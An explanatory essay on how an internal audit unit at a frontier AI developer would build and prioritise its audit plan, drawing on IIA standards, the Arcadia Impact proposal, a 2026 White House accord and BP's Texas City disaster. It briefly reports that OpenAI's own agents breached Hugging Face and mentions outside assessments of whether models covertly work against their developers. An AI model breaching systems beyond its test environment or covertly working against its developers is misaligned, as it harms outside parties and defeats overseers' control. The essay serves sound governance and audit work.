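# What an Internal Audit Unit at a Frontier AI Developer Would Audit, and in What Order

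## What internal audit does and how it plans its work

Internal audit is a unit inside an organisation that checks, on behalf of the board of directors, whether the organisation's governance, risk management and controls work. A control is anything managers or the board do to reduce a risk, such as locking a door, requiring a second signature on a payment, or making software pass an automated test before it goes live. Internal auditors gather evidence on whether the controls work and report their findings to the board. They do not operate the controls or make decisions for the people who do.

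The internal audit unit is independent because its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. The chief audit executive typically also reports to the chief executive on day-to-day administrative matters. An external auditor comes from outside the company. For example, an accounting firm such as KPMG or EY checks whether a company's financial statements follow a recognised accounting standard. People outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" more loosely for any check that a company carries out on itself, including a test of a single AI model by the staff who built it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the two senses and uses the narrower one. He argues that companies building the most capable general-purpose models need such a unit because dangerous capabilities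 can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and internal auditors could find ineffective risk practices and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international association with more than 265,000 members, sets the profession's rules. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) uses "must" for requirements and "should" and "may" for common or preferred practices. An independent assessor must examine an internal audit unit's work against the Standards at least once every five years. Not every organisation is obliged to have such a unit, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, but the institute regards having one as good practice.

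### The three lines

In a large company, many teams handle risk, including legal, compliance and security. Without coordination, they duplicate work in some places and leave gaps in others. The IIA's Three Lines Model addresses this by grouping people according to their relation to a risk. The model appeared in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", and the IIA published the latest version on 8 July 2026. The revision keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). Management is the first line, which owns the risks and designs and operates the controls. The second line consists of specialists who give expertise and support, and also monitor and challenge management. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board independent assurance about the work of the other two.

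Suppose an AI developer is about to release a new model. The research and product teams that built it are responsible for the risk of releasing it. They run the tests, fix the problems they find and build the safeguards. A separate safety-risk team sets the testing method, reviews the results and objects if the evidence seems weak. Internal auditors review the records of several releases to check whether the promised tests took place, whether the safety-risk team saw the results before the decision, and what happened to its objections. They do not rerun the tests or vote on the release.

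Teams do not always fit one line. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 wording, Marks points out that an information security department designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, and also advises and challenges other departments, which is second-line work. He thinks the new definition of the second line is too broad to show who belongs there. This is a practical problem at an AI developer, where the same safety researchers may write a test, run it and judge the result. Instead of relying on the label, an auditor can ask who does the work and who checks it in each process. If the same person does both, the process has no second line, even if the organisation chart shows one.

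The chief audit executive sometimes also takes on second-line duties, such as running the company's risk department. The IIA accepts this only with safeguards for the audit unit's independence, since the unit would otherwise be auditing its own head.

### The basic terms

An engagement is a single audit assignment with its own objectives and scope, such as "access to model weights, January to June". Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most engagements produce assurance. The IIA's practice guide *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (July 2025) defines assurance in its glossary as a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence about an activity "when compared to established criteria". A report concluding that a control does not work is also assurance, and it gives the board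 something reliable to act on. Auditors also do advisory work, such as commenting on the design of a new process, but this work does not provide assurance.

Criteria are the stated requirements against which auditors compare what people did. In a financial audit, these are accounting rules. For safety work at an AI developer, the obvious source is the company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such policies typically rely on deployment gates, decision points that a model may not pass without stated evidence and approval. Gates suit auditing well because they leave a record of whether someone approved the model, when, and with which documents.

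Auditors also separate inherent risk, which exists before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. For the theft of model weights, the inherent risk is the risk if any employee could copy the file and no log recorded who opened it. The residual risk is what remains once the company has limited access to a few people, required a second person's approval and set up alerts for large downloads. An auditor cannot start from residual risk, because an estimate of it is accurate only if the controls work. Managers tend to think in terms of residual risk, as the IIA observes in its guide, and that is reasonable for everyday purposes. But if the second approver grants every request, the approval control is well designed but does not work in practice, and the true risk is much closer to the inherent level than management believes.

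### What a finding consists of

When practice departs from the criteria, the auditors write a finding, which conventionally has five parts: criteria, condition, cause, effect and recommendation. In an invented example, a developer's policy requires the head of safety to sign the report on a model's dangerous-capability evaluations before the model passes the deployment gate. These evaluations test whether the model could help cause severe harm. The auditors examine all ten releases of the past year.

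| Part | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Criteria: what should happen | The head of safety signs the evaluation report before release. |
| Condition: what did happen | In three of ten releases the signature came after release, by two, five and nine days. |
| Cause: why the two differ | The release software displays whether a signature exists but lets engineers go ahead without one. |
| Effect: what follows, or could | For up to nine days the public used models whose test results the responsible person had not accepted. A dangerous result could have gone unread for as long. |
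| Recommendation: what to change | Alter the software so that it blocks an unsigned release. The head of engineering does this by an agreed date. |

The remedy depends on the cause. If the auditors had stopped at "the head of safety signed late", the natural remedy would have been an email reminder, and the next rushed launch would have had the same result. The IIA glossary describes a root cause as the underlying reason for the difference between criteria and condition, and here that reason is software that treats a mandatory step as optional. Nobody came to harm in the example, so under effect the auditors can describe only what the weakness made possible. The signature exists to catch a report that is not fine, and the company would have shipped that release too. This remains true even if a manager replies, correctly, that all three reports turned out to be fine.

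A finding stays open after the report goes out. One of the IIA Standards is solely about confirming that management has made the agreed changes.

### The planning cycle

An audit unit cannot examine everything, so much of the chief audit executive's influence lies in choosing engagements. Standard 9.4 of the IIA Standards requires the chief audit executive to base the audit plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and to take into account the views of the board and senior management. The plan must consider coverage of IT governance (how the company directs and controls its technology), fraud risk, the effectiveness of compliance and ethics programmes, and other high-risk areas. Because the plan only has to consider these areas, a chief audit executive may leave fraud out of a given year's plan, provided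 the assessment gives a reason. The plan must also identify the people, money and technology the work will need.

The IIA's 2025 guide arranges these duties into a cycle. Unlike the Standards, the guide is not mandatory, and the institute expects users to adapt it to their own organisation.

Internal auditors begin by studying the organisation. They read the strategic plan, board minutes, policies, process maps and the reports of regulators and outside auditors. They also talk to people, from executives to the staff who do the work. The IIA sees some value in informal conversations, where employees may raise concerns that they would not mention in a formal meeting. An auditor at an AI developer might first learn from such a conversation that a team has fallen behind on its testing.

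The unit then draws up its audit universe, a list of everything in the organisation that it could audit. Each entry, called an auditable unit, can be a department, a process, a computer system, a legal entity, a legal requirement, or an important supplier if the contract gives the company the right to audit it. The list can be organised in different ways, but the IIA advises following management's own division of the business where one exists. Some companies check the list against the staff directory for missing teams. At a frontier developer, the list would include both payroll and the storage of model weights.

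The auditors then assess the risk of each unit, usually by rating how bad an event would be and how likely it is. They estimate the inherent risk, judge how well the controls work, and arrive at the residual risk. In the guide's worked example, three units have moderate inherent risk. The one with adequate controls has low residual risk, while the other two, whose controls need improvement or are inadequate, stay moderate. Many companies already have a risk department with its own register of risks. The chief audit executive should use that register only after the audit unit has reviewed and validated it and concluded that the company's risk management is effective. Otherwise, a risk that management had overlooked or played down would also be missing from the audit plan.

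Others may already check some of these areas, so the guide also recommends an assurance map, a table that lists each major risk and who provides evidence about it, such as the compliance team, a regulator or an outside accounting firm. The map shows where checks are duplicated or missing. Internal audit adds most where residual risk is highest, so a dangerous activity that others check well may need less of its time than a less dangerous one that nobody checks. The chief audit executive can rely on other people's work but remains responsible for the conclusions and must periodically reassess whether that reliance is justified.

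The ratings can also determine how often each unit is audited. The IIA's non-binding examples are at least once a year, or every 12 to 18 months, for units with high residual risk; every 19 to 24 months for moderate risk; and every 25 to 36 months, or never, for low risk. A company may instead set no fixed intervals and decide when to audit from an ongoing risk assessment, sometimes with the help of continuous auditing, the automated testing of controls at short intervals. In heavily regulated industries such as finance, the law may set a minimum frequency for certain audits even where the risk is low. These audits use staff time that other audits also need, and the guide advises, among other things, keeping their scope to the required minimum.

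Staff time ultimately limits the plan. The guide starts from 2,080 hours a year for a full-time employee (40 hours a week for 52 weeks) and subtracts leave, training, meetings, follow-up of old findings and a reserve for unexpected requests. The chief audit executive adds few audit hours, since managing and supervising often takes about 80 percent of their time. As an invented example, suppose the deductions take a third of each auditor's year and an average engagement needs 400 hours. Five auditors could then complete about 17 engagements a year. Auditing all 60 units on a list would take about three and a half years, longer than even the 36 months in the guide's example for low-risk units.

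An audit unit can be short of expertise as well as hours. An engagement on model evaluations needs somebody who understands them, and few career auditors do. The IIA's suggestions include training, hiring, contracting outside specialists and borrowing an expert from elsewhere in the company as a "guest auditor". At an AI developer, the borrowed expert would probably come from the research organisation under audit or have friends there, and the chief audit executive would have to keep them from auditing their own team's work.

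The chief audit executive takes the draft to senior management for comment and then to the board, which must approve it. Standard 9.4 requires the chief audit executive to tell the board and senior management how limited resources affect coverage, why the plan omits an engagement in a high-risk area, where stakeholders have made conflicting demands, and whether anyone has restricted the auditors' scope or access to information. These disclosures matter most when management presses for changes to the plan. If the head of research wants the audit of model testing to wait until after a launch, the chief audit executive may agree, but should tell the board about the request and the gap it leaves in coverage.

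The audit plan can change after it is approved. The IIA advises reviewing the current year's plan at least quarterly if the company plans several years ahead, and some audit units do so monthly. A new law, a change of leadership, a new system or an unexpected warning sign in another audit can justify a revision. Significant changes go back to the board for approval. Under the guide, the board, senior management and the chief audit executive agree beforehand on what counts as significant.

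## Building the list of auditable areas: the Arcadia Impact proposal and the rules that require audits

An area missing from the audit universe gets no risk rating, so it cannot reach the audit plan however dangerous it is. Bank auditors can start from lists that other banks have used for decades, but auditors at a frontier AI developer have much less to copy. They need to work from the harms the company could cause, the rules that apply to it and its organisation chart, because each turns up areas that the others miss.

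### Starting from risks

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) show how to turn a list of dangers into a list of things to audit. They wrote the paper at the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. They begin with a risk register, a table in which a company records and scores what could go wrong. Their example register does not describe a real company.

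| Risk | Score | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a model's hacking skills for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Q4 2025 |
| A state steals model weights | 15 | Steady | Q3 2025 |
| A model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 15 | Rising | No date |
| An evaluation misses a dangerous capability | 10 | Rising | No date |
| Someone inside the company misuses an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |

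The register gives each risk a single score that reflects both likelihood and impact. Many companies score the two from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Under that method, a 15 could mean a possible catastrophe (3 × 5) or a near-certain moderate harm (5 × 3). A board would treat these very differently, so a real register should show both numbers. The risks also depend on each other. If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the company will also underrate the cyber and weapons risks, so the score of 10 for a missed capability looks low. The weapons risk shares the top score and is rising, but it has no assessment date.

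The next step is to trace how a risk turns into harm. Suppose a criminal wants a released model to write an attack on a hospital's network. Before the release, the developer's evaluations should have revealed that the model could do this, and the people who approved the release should have taken the result into account. When the criminal makes the request, it should be blocked by a safety classifier, a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. If the request gets through, the monitoring team should notice the suspicious use, and the incident team should cut off the account and limit the damage. The attack reaches the hospital only if several of these defences fail.

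Gomez and colleagues call each defence a control point and treat each one as a candidate for audit. The cyber-misuse risk yields five auditable units: evaluations of cyber capability, safety classifiers, monitoring after release, incident response, and the governance of release decisions. One unit can address several risks. The incident team that stops a hacker from misusing a model would also handle a theft of model weights, so one audit of incident response gives the board evidence about both.

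These engagements take a lot of auditor time. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to the cyber evaluations, 100 to the classifiers and 80 to incident response. At eight hours a day, these three of the five units would take 2,240 hours, which is more than one full-time auditor's year even before deducting leave and training.

An auditor who starts from risks will find only the harms that somebody has thought of. The sample register covers people misusing or stealing the model, but no row describes a model that attacks someone unprompted, although Gomez and colleagues name autonomous behaviour elsewhere in the paper as one of the main areas of catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor who copied the sample would have had no reason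 to list the controls that keep a model inside its test environment.

### What an audit of each layer can show

Gomez and colleagues sort auditable units into three layers: the model, the systems around it, and the people who make decisions about it. (The IIA's three lines instead classify who handles a risk.) A single release can raise questions at every layer. At the model level, auditors would examine whether the dangerous-capability tests measured what the developer thought they did. At the system level, they would check whether the release software blocks a model with no signed test report. At the governance level, they would ask who had the authority to approve the release and whether that person saw the test results.

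Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But they need scarce specialists, they can delay a release, and their findings soon go out of date because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. They also don't show whether a thief could copy the weights. Many developers already do some of this work by having outside evaluators test models before release.

System-level audits test whether access restrictions, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily operation. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed, and the findings stay valid longer because a company changes its infrastructure less often than its models. An audit of the monitoring system can establish that staff would notice someone bypassing the safeguards, but not how often people succeed in bypassing them or whether the company should have released the model.

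Governance-level audits are the cheapest, because the auditors mostly read documents and interview people. But a company can have good paperwork and bad engineering. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Its risk registers and incident-handling policies would have reassured an auditor who read only those documents, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

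The paper also rates governance findings as the longest-lasting, because companies rarely change who decides what. That is doubtful for this industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that it still exists. If outsiders cannot tell whether a team exists, an audit report from the previous autumn may name an owner who has since moved on. The auditors should call to confirm the owner of each unit every time they revise the plan.

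### Starting from rules

Laws and voluntary commitments put areas on the list whatever the risk register contains. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of checks that each company should set up, and each layer adds something to the audit universe:

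- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment, particularly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". This adds monitoring during training and the containment of test environments, the area that the sample register missed.
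- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An internal auditor can check how the company chose this outsider and how much it let them see.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the people who run them and from the internal and external auditors. The auditable question is whether those reports arrive complete and in time for the committee to act.

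A company could satisfy the accord's wording on the internal team without having an internal audit unit, because the accord does not place the team outside management. A group inside the research department that tests and repairs the controls would seem to qualify, although under the IIA's model that is first- or second-line work.

The accord is voluntary and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that legislators may later turn its measures into law. Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord defines neither who may carry out the external assessments nor what makes them independent. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Business Standard's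 *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method. An auditor can therefore use the accord to decide what belongs on the list, but needs other documents to judge whether a control is good enough.

Some of that detail came on 3 December 2026, when the administration met the signatories and announced dates, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. An auditor can check all of these from appointment letters, contracts and minutes, but will need longer to find out whether the team has any real authority.

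OpenAI had already announced external assessments in a post of 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organisations will examine its models from inside the company. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training.

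The extent of these assessors' access is disputed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything from conversations with employees that it cannot establish independently.

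The programme belongs on an internal audit unit's assurance map as partial coverage. Its assignments concern alignment, monitoring and testing, so the unit would still need other evidence on who approves a release and how the company protects its weights. Internal auditors should also have access that the assessors lack. Gomez and colleagues note that the IIA Standards call for unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. For the most sensitive material, such as the weights, the paper suggests safeguards like monitored, time-limited sessions.

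Developers may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, Commitment 8 of the code requires a signatory to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how the company identifies, ranks, reduces, monitors and controls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify whether an internal audit unit or someone else does the assessing. Developers who do not sign must still meet the Act's own requirements.

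Commitment 8 adds the risk-management process itself to the list. Auditors should validate management's risk register before relying on it in any case, but listing the process as an auditable unit means it can have its own audit. In that audit, they could ask who wrote the register, who could object to a score, and why the weapons risk has no assessment date.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. It is meant to bind the developers it covers, whereas the accord depends on their consent. Internal auditors cannot independently audit their own employer, but they can check a year beforehand whether the records an outside auditor will ask for exist. If nobody kept the minutes of a release decision in 2027, the company cannot properly recreate them in 2028.

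### Starting from the organisation chart

A frontier developer also pays salaries, files tax returns, rents offices and buys computing power. None of these activities is on a pathway to a catastrophic cyberattack, and neither the accord nor the EU code mentions them, so an audit universe built from those sources would leave them out. To fill this gap, the auditors go through the organisation chart, ask the head of each department what it does, and add any missing activities to the list.

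The unit might add a payroll audit to check whether the company pays people who do not exist, and a tax audit to check whether it withholds the right amount when staff sell shares. In procurement, an auditor would check whether one employee can both choose a supplier and approve its invoices.

Some of these units also matter for safety. Suppose the security system removes an employee's access when the personnel system records a departure. If payroll staff enter departures at the end of each month, an engineer who resigns on the 2nd could keep access to model weights for four weeks. An audit of payroll would find the delay, but the security team might not, because its own system would be working correctly from the personnel data.

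The chart is a poor guide to work that crosses departments. Releasing a model involves research, security, legal and product staff, and each department head may describe only their own part. The auditors should therefore also take each unit that came from a risk or a rule and ask who owns it. If two executives name each other, the auditors can report the unclear ownership as a finding before any engagement begins.

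The table below merges the results. Areas such as payroll and tax fall outside the three layers of Gomez and colleagues, so they are labeled "company-wide". The owners listed are typical roles, which vary by company.

| Auditable unit | Layer | Typical owner | Source of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Model | Head of safety testing | Safety framework, which California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow; written test methods |
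| Safety classifiers | Model | Head of safeguards | Safety framework; internal limits on missed requests |
| Containment of test environments | System | Head of research infrastructure | White House accord; network-isolation rules |
| Monitoring in training, internal use and after release | System | Head of monitoring | White House accord; monitoring procedures |
| Protection of model weights and secrets | System | Head of information security | Safety framework; security standards such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework |
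| Changes to models already in use | System | Head of product engineering | Change-approval procedure |
| Incident response | System | Head of security operations | Response plan; legal reporting deadlines |
| Release decisions | Governance | Executive named in the safety framework | Safety framework; record of required approvals |
| Risk assessment and register | Governance | Chief risk officer | EU code, Commitment 8 |
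| Board reporting and outside assessors | Governance | General counsel | White House accord; assessors' contracts; Illinois SB 315 |
| Payroll and share awards | Company-wide | Head of human resources | Employment contracts; payroll-tax law |
| Tax | Company-wide | Head of tax | Tax law in each country |
| Procurement and suppliers | Company-wide | Head of procurement | Purchasing policy; supplier contracts |
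| Financial reporting | Company-wide | Chief financial officer | Accounting standards |

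## BP's Texas City refinery: how routine measures can hide a rare catastrophe

An audit unit that covers both payroll and the storage of model weights has to decide which to examine first. Most companies start from the figures they already have, which mostly describe small events because those happen often enough to be counted. BP, the British oil company, judged the safety of its refinery in Texas City, Texas, by such figures until an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Two later investigations examined BP's safety audits in detail, and they explain how managers came to underrate the danger and why regular audits did not correct that mistake.

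### The explosion

On 23 March 2005 workers restarted a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report on the accident, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control screen showed about 8 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and ran into a drum whose stack was open to the air. It shot out of the stack, evaporated and caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck.

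The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. Managers knew before the restart that the level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the indicator's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and operators had not reported it.

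BP commissioned the second investigation at the Board's urging. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The panel examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries and left the causes of the explosion to the Board.

### What the injury rate measured

Refineries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people at once, including people living nearby. Handrails and protective clothing prevent everyday injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking.

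The Baker panel found that BP mainly used injury rates to judge process safety too. The standard American rate counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year and leaves out deaths. BP included deaths but counted each one as a single injury, so an accident that killed 15 people would add as much to the rate as 15 sprained wrists. In 2003 and 2004 this rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, in which safety made up 10 percent of the bonus and cost-cutting 50 percent.

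In March 2004 a burst furnace pipe caused a $30 million fire at the refinery, and in May a contractor died in a fall. In July the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. In August the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of the year's process safety losses across BP's refineries. The manager added that process safety was easy to ignore because its accidents, though severe, were infrequent. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a BP safety executive later said that senior management had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, could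 miss the same danger because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

Counting disasters instead of injuries would not have helped much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neglect raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The refinery would still have a 95 percent chance of avoiding one the next year, so a year without an explosion is weak evidence that the danger has not grown. Managers have to track more frequent problems that can lead to a disaster, such as overdue inspections, leaks and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

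Those records can also mislead, because they depend on staff to file them. From 2000 to 2005 Texas City reported 14 major incidents and only five "high-potential incidents", BP's term for events that could easily have become major ones. The panel would have expected many more near-disasters than disasters, and concluded that staff were probably failing to notice or report them. An auditor who relied on these records would have greatly underestimated the likelihood of a catastrophe.

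An AI developer could make the same mistake. The service outages and customer complaints it tracks could fall every quarter while staff stop reviewing who can copy the model weights.

### Why the audits did not help

The law required process safety audits of each refinery at least every three years, and BP carried them out. Reports on Texas City date from 1998, 2001 and 2004. The last team visited in March 2004, a year before the explosion. It looked at the unit that later exploded, but none of its findings mentioned that unit.

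Each audit lasted about one working week. Covering all 30 of Texas City's process units would have meant finishing six a day, so the auditors examined only a sample.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the auditors concentrated on management systems and did not verify what workers actually did, and BP's own investigators agreed. The Baker panel, however, reports that audit teams across the five refineries spent 60 to 70 percent of their time checking compliance in the field, mostly by talking to operators, maintenance workers and contractors. Both accounts could be right if the auditors accepted what people told them as proof. For example, technicians at Texas City could truthfully have told an auditor that they tested an alarm on the drum, but they often did so by pushing its float with a rod, which concealed damage to the float.

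BP required audit team members to have ten years of refinery experience. It did not require auditing experience and gave them no audit training. Almost all of them were BP employees from other sites, who tended to share the company's view of what was normal. The panel's consultants found that audit teams at three refineries had classed apparent breaches of regulations or BP policy as suggestions for improvement. An AI developer that staffs its audits with its own researchers runs the same risk. They will understand the evaluations but may not question a shortcut that everyone in their field takes.

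Follow-up was the weakest part of the audits. Findings went to the refinery's own management, which set the deadlines and decided when the work was complete. Nobody outside the refinery checked until the next audit, up to three years later. At BP's Cherry Point refinery, in Washington state, managers had closed a 2002 finding about testing the fire-water systems. Auditors in 2005 found that the tests still hadn't been done and wrote that the closure reflected "intent of compliance—not actual compliance". At Texas City in 1998, 44 percent of the actions from hazard studies were late, and the 2001 team found some that had been open since 1993. Texas City completed 95 percent of its process safety actions in 2002. BP dropped the completion rate from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate was 79 percent.

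BP also had an internal audit unit in London, which correctly identified the problem. In March 2004 it reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and reported that business units did not understand or address major hazards, and that leaders were not closing audit actions. The head of refining and marketing responded by ordering reviews of compliance with BP's "Golden Rules", which mostly covered personal safety matters such as working at heights, lifting loads and entering confined spaces. Managers could therefore record a response to the audit report without reducing the major hazards it described.

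Carolyn Merritt, chair of the US Chemical Safety Board, said that executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits and risk information (Claims Journal, 2007). If the information never reached them, the company has to fix its reporting, but if it did and nobody acted, the chief audit executive has to tell the directors plainly which findings management has left open and for how long. BP's reporting had at least one serious gap, since reports to group executives and the board of directors omitted the refinery's three major accidents.

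After the explosion, BP moved process safety audits into a separate group, planned to hire about half of that group's auditors from outside, and lengthened the fieldwork to ten days. The auditors were to track every finding and take overdue ones to the group chief executive. The Baker panel thought these changes would greatly improve the audits if BP sustained them, but it reported too early to see results. A fatal naphtha release and fire later occurred at the Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had reviewed, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City.

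### How risk scores repeat the mistake

BP's managers watched a measure dominated by small accidents. An audit unit can make the same mistake with a table of risk scores, even when the table includes the rare catastrophe. An appendix to the IIA's planning guide gives an example in which auditors add a risk's ratings for likelihood and impact. A catastrophe that almost never happens gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a total of 6. A minor loss that happens constantly gets 5 and 2, a total of 7, so it ranks higher. Multiplying the ratings widens the gap, with the catastrophe scoring 5 and the minor loss 10.

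The impact scale also gives every loss of $25 million or more the same top rating of 5. The Texas City furnace fire of March 2004 cost $30 million and killed nobody, while the explosion a year later cost at least 50 times as much and killed 15 people. Both would get 5 for impact, and the fire would probably rank higher overall because such fires are more common. The IIA advises that impact should usually weigh more than likelihood, but adding the two ratings gives them equal weight.

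Expected loss, the average yearly cost of a risk, is a check on the scores. It equals the number of times the event happens per year multiplied by the average cost each time. The figures below are invented.

| | Billing errors | Cyberattack carried out with the developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 a year | Once in 100 years |
| Loss each time | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Ratings added | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
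| Ratings multiplied | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $100 million |

Both scoring methods rank the billing errors first, although the cyberattack's expected annual loss is 100 times as large. The attack's frequency of once in 100 years is an estimate, so the auditors should recalculate the loss with a frequency ten times lower and ten times higher. At once in 1,000 years, the expected annual loss falls to $10 million, still ten times that of the billing errors. At once in ten years, it rises to $1 billion. The billing errors have the larger expected loss only if the attack is rarer than once in 10,000 years.

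Other comparisons are less certain. If cloud outages cost the company $30 million a year, the cyberattack ranks above them if it is expected once in 100 years, but below them if it is expected once in 1,000. The auditors should then tell the board that the order depends on a guess about how often such an attack would happen.

Expected loss can understate the risk of rare, ruinous events because it averages them over many years. A company may lose nothing in most years and $10 billion in one, and if that would bankrupt it, the risk should rank higher than the average suggests. Much of the damage would also fall on other people, such as the patients of an attacked hospital, so a company that counted only its own costs would rank the risk too low.

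Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, made the general case against such scoring in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that turns ratings of frequency and severity into a priority. Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent risks are mild and rare ones severe, as is roughly the case at a refinery and at an AI developer, a matrix can do worse than random choice. The errors depend on which risks a company puts into the matrix, so one can still help managers separate obviously large risks from obviously small ones.

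### Better ways to rank

The simplest fix is an impact scale with no top rating, on which each point means ten times as much as the one before. If an impact of 1 stands for $1,000 and 2 for $10,000, then $10 billion scores 8. Likelihood works the same way, from 1 for once in 100 years to 5 for 100 times a year, with 0 and below for anything rarer. The billing errors still score 5 + 2 = 7, but the cyberattack now scores 1 + 8 = 9. The two-point difference means a factor of 100, which matches the ratio of their expected losses.

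Adding the ratings is correct here because each one is, apart from a constant, the exponent of a power of ten, and adding exponents multiplies the numbers they represent. Multiplying the ratings is still wrong on this scale, since it gives the billing errors a score of 10 and the cyberattack a score of 8. If ratings were capped at 5, the $10 billion loss would be rated the same as a $10 million loss.

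The audit plan should also require an audit at least once a year of any area whose failure could be catastrophic, whatever its score. Otherwise, under the IIA's sample intervals, an area with a low residual risk rating could go three years without an audit, or never have one, even if the rating depends on controls that nobody has tested recently.

BP met the legal minimum, so its record shows that a minimum is not enough by itself. A useful rule would therefore require auditors to test a sample of controls in each audit, by operating them or watching somebody do so. It would also require that at least one auditor come from outside the company or have no ties to the team under audit, and that someone other than the responsible manager confirm that earlier findings are fixed. Otherwise, a company could comply with a one-week visit each year and three more reports listing the same overdue work.

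After meeting the minimum, the auditors still have most of their time to allocate, and here the size of a risk matters less than how much an audit could reduce it. Suppose two areas each have an expected loss of $100 million a year. Outside specialists tested the first area last month, so another audit might cut the loss by 1 percent, or $1 million. Nobody has tested the second, and an audit there might cut the loss by 20 percent, or $20 million. If both audits take the same number of hours, the second area should be audited first. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be rough, but the auditors can often tell which audit is likely to reduce losses more.

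The same reasoning would have led to an audit of how managers at Texas City followed up on earlier findings. By 2004, three teams had already reported that the refinery's equipment inspections were late. The directors still needed to know why those findings remained open and which manager had the authority and money to close them.

### The problem of guessed probabilities

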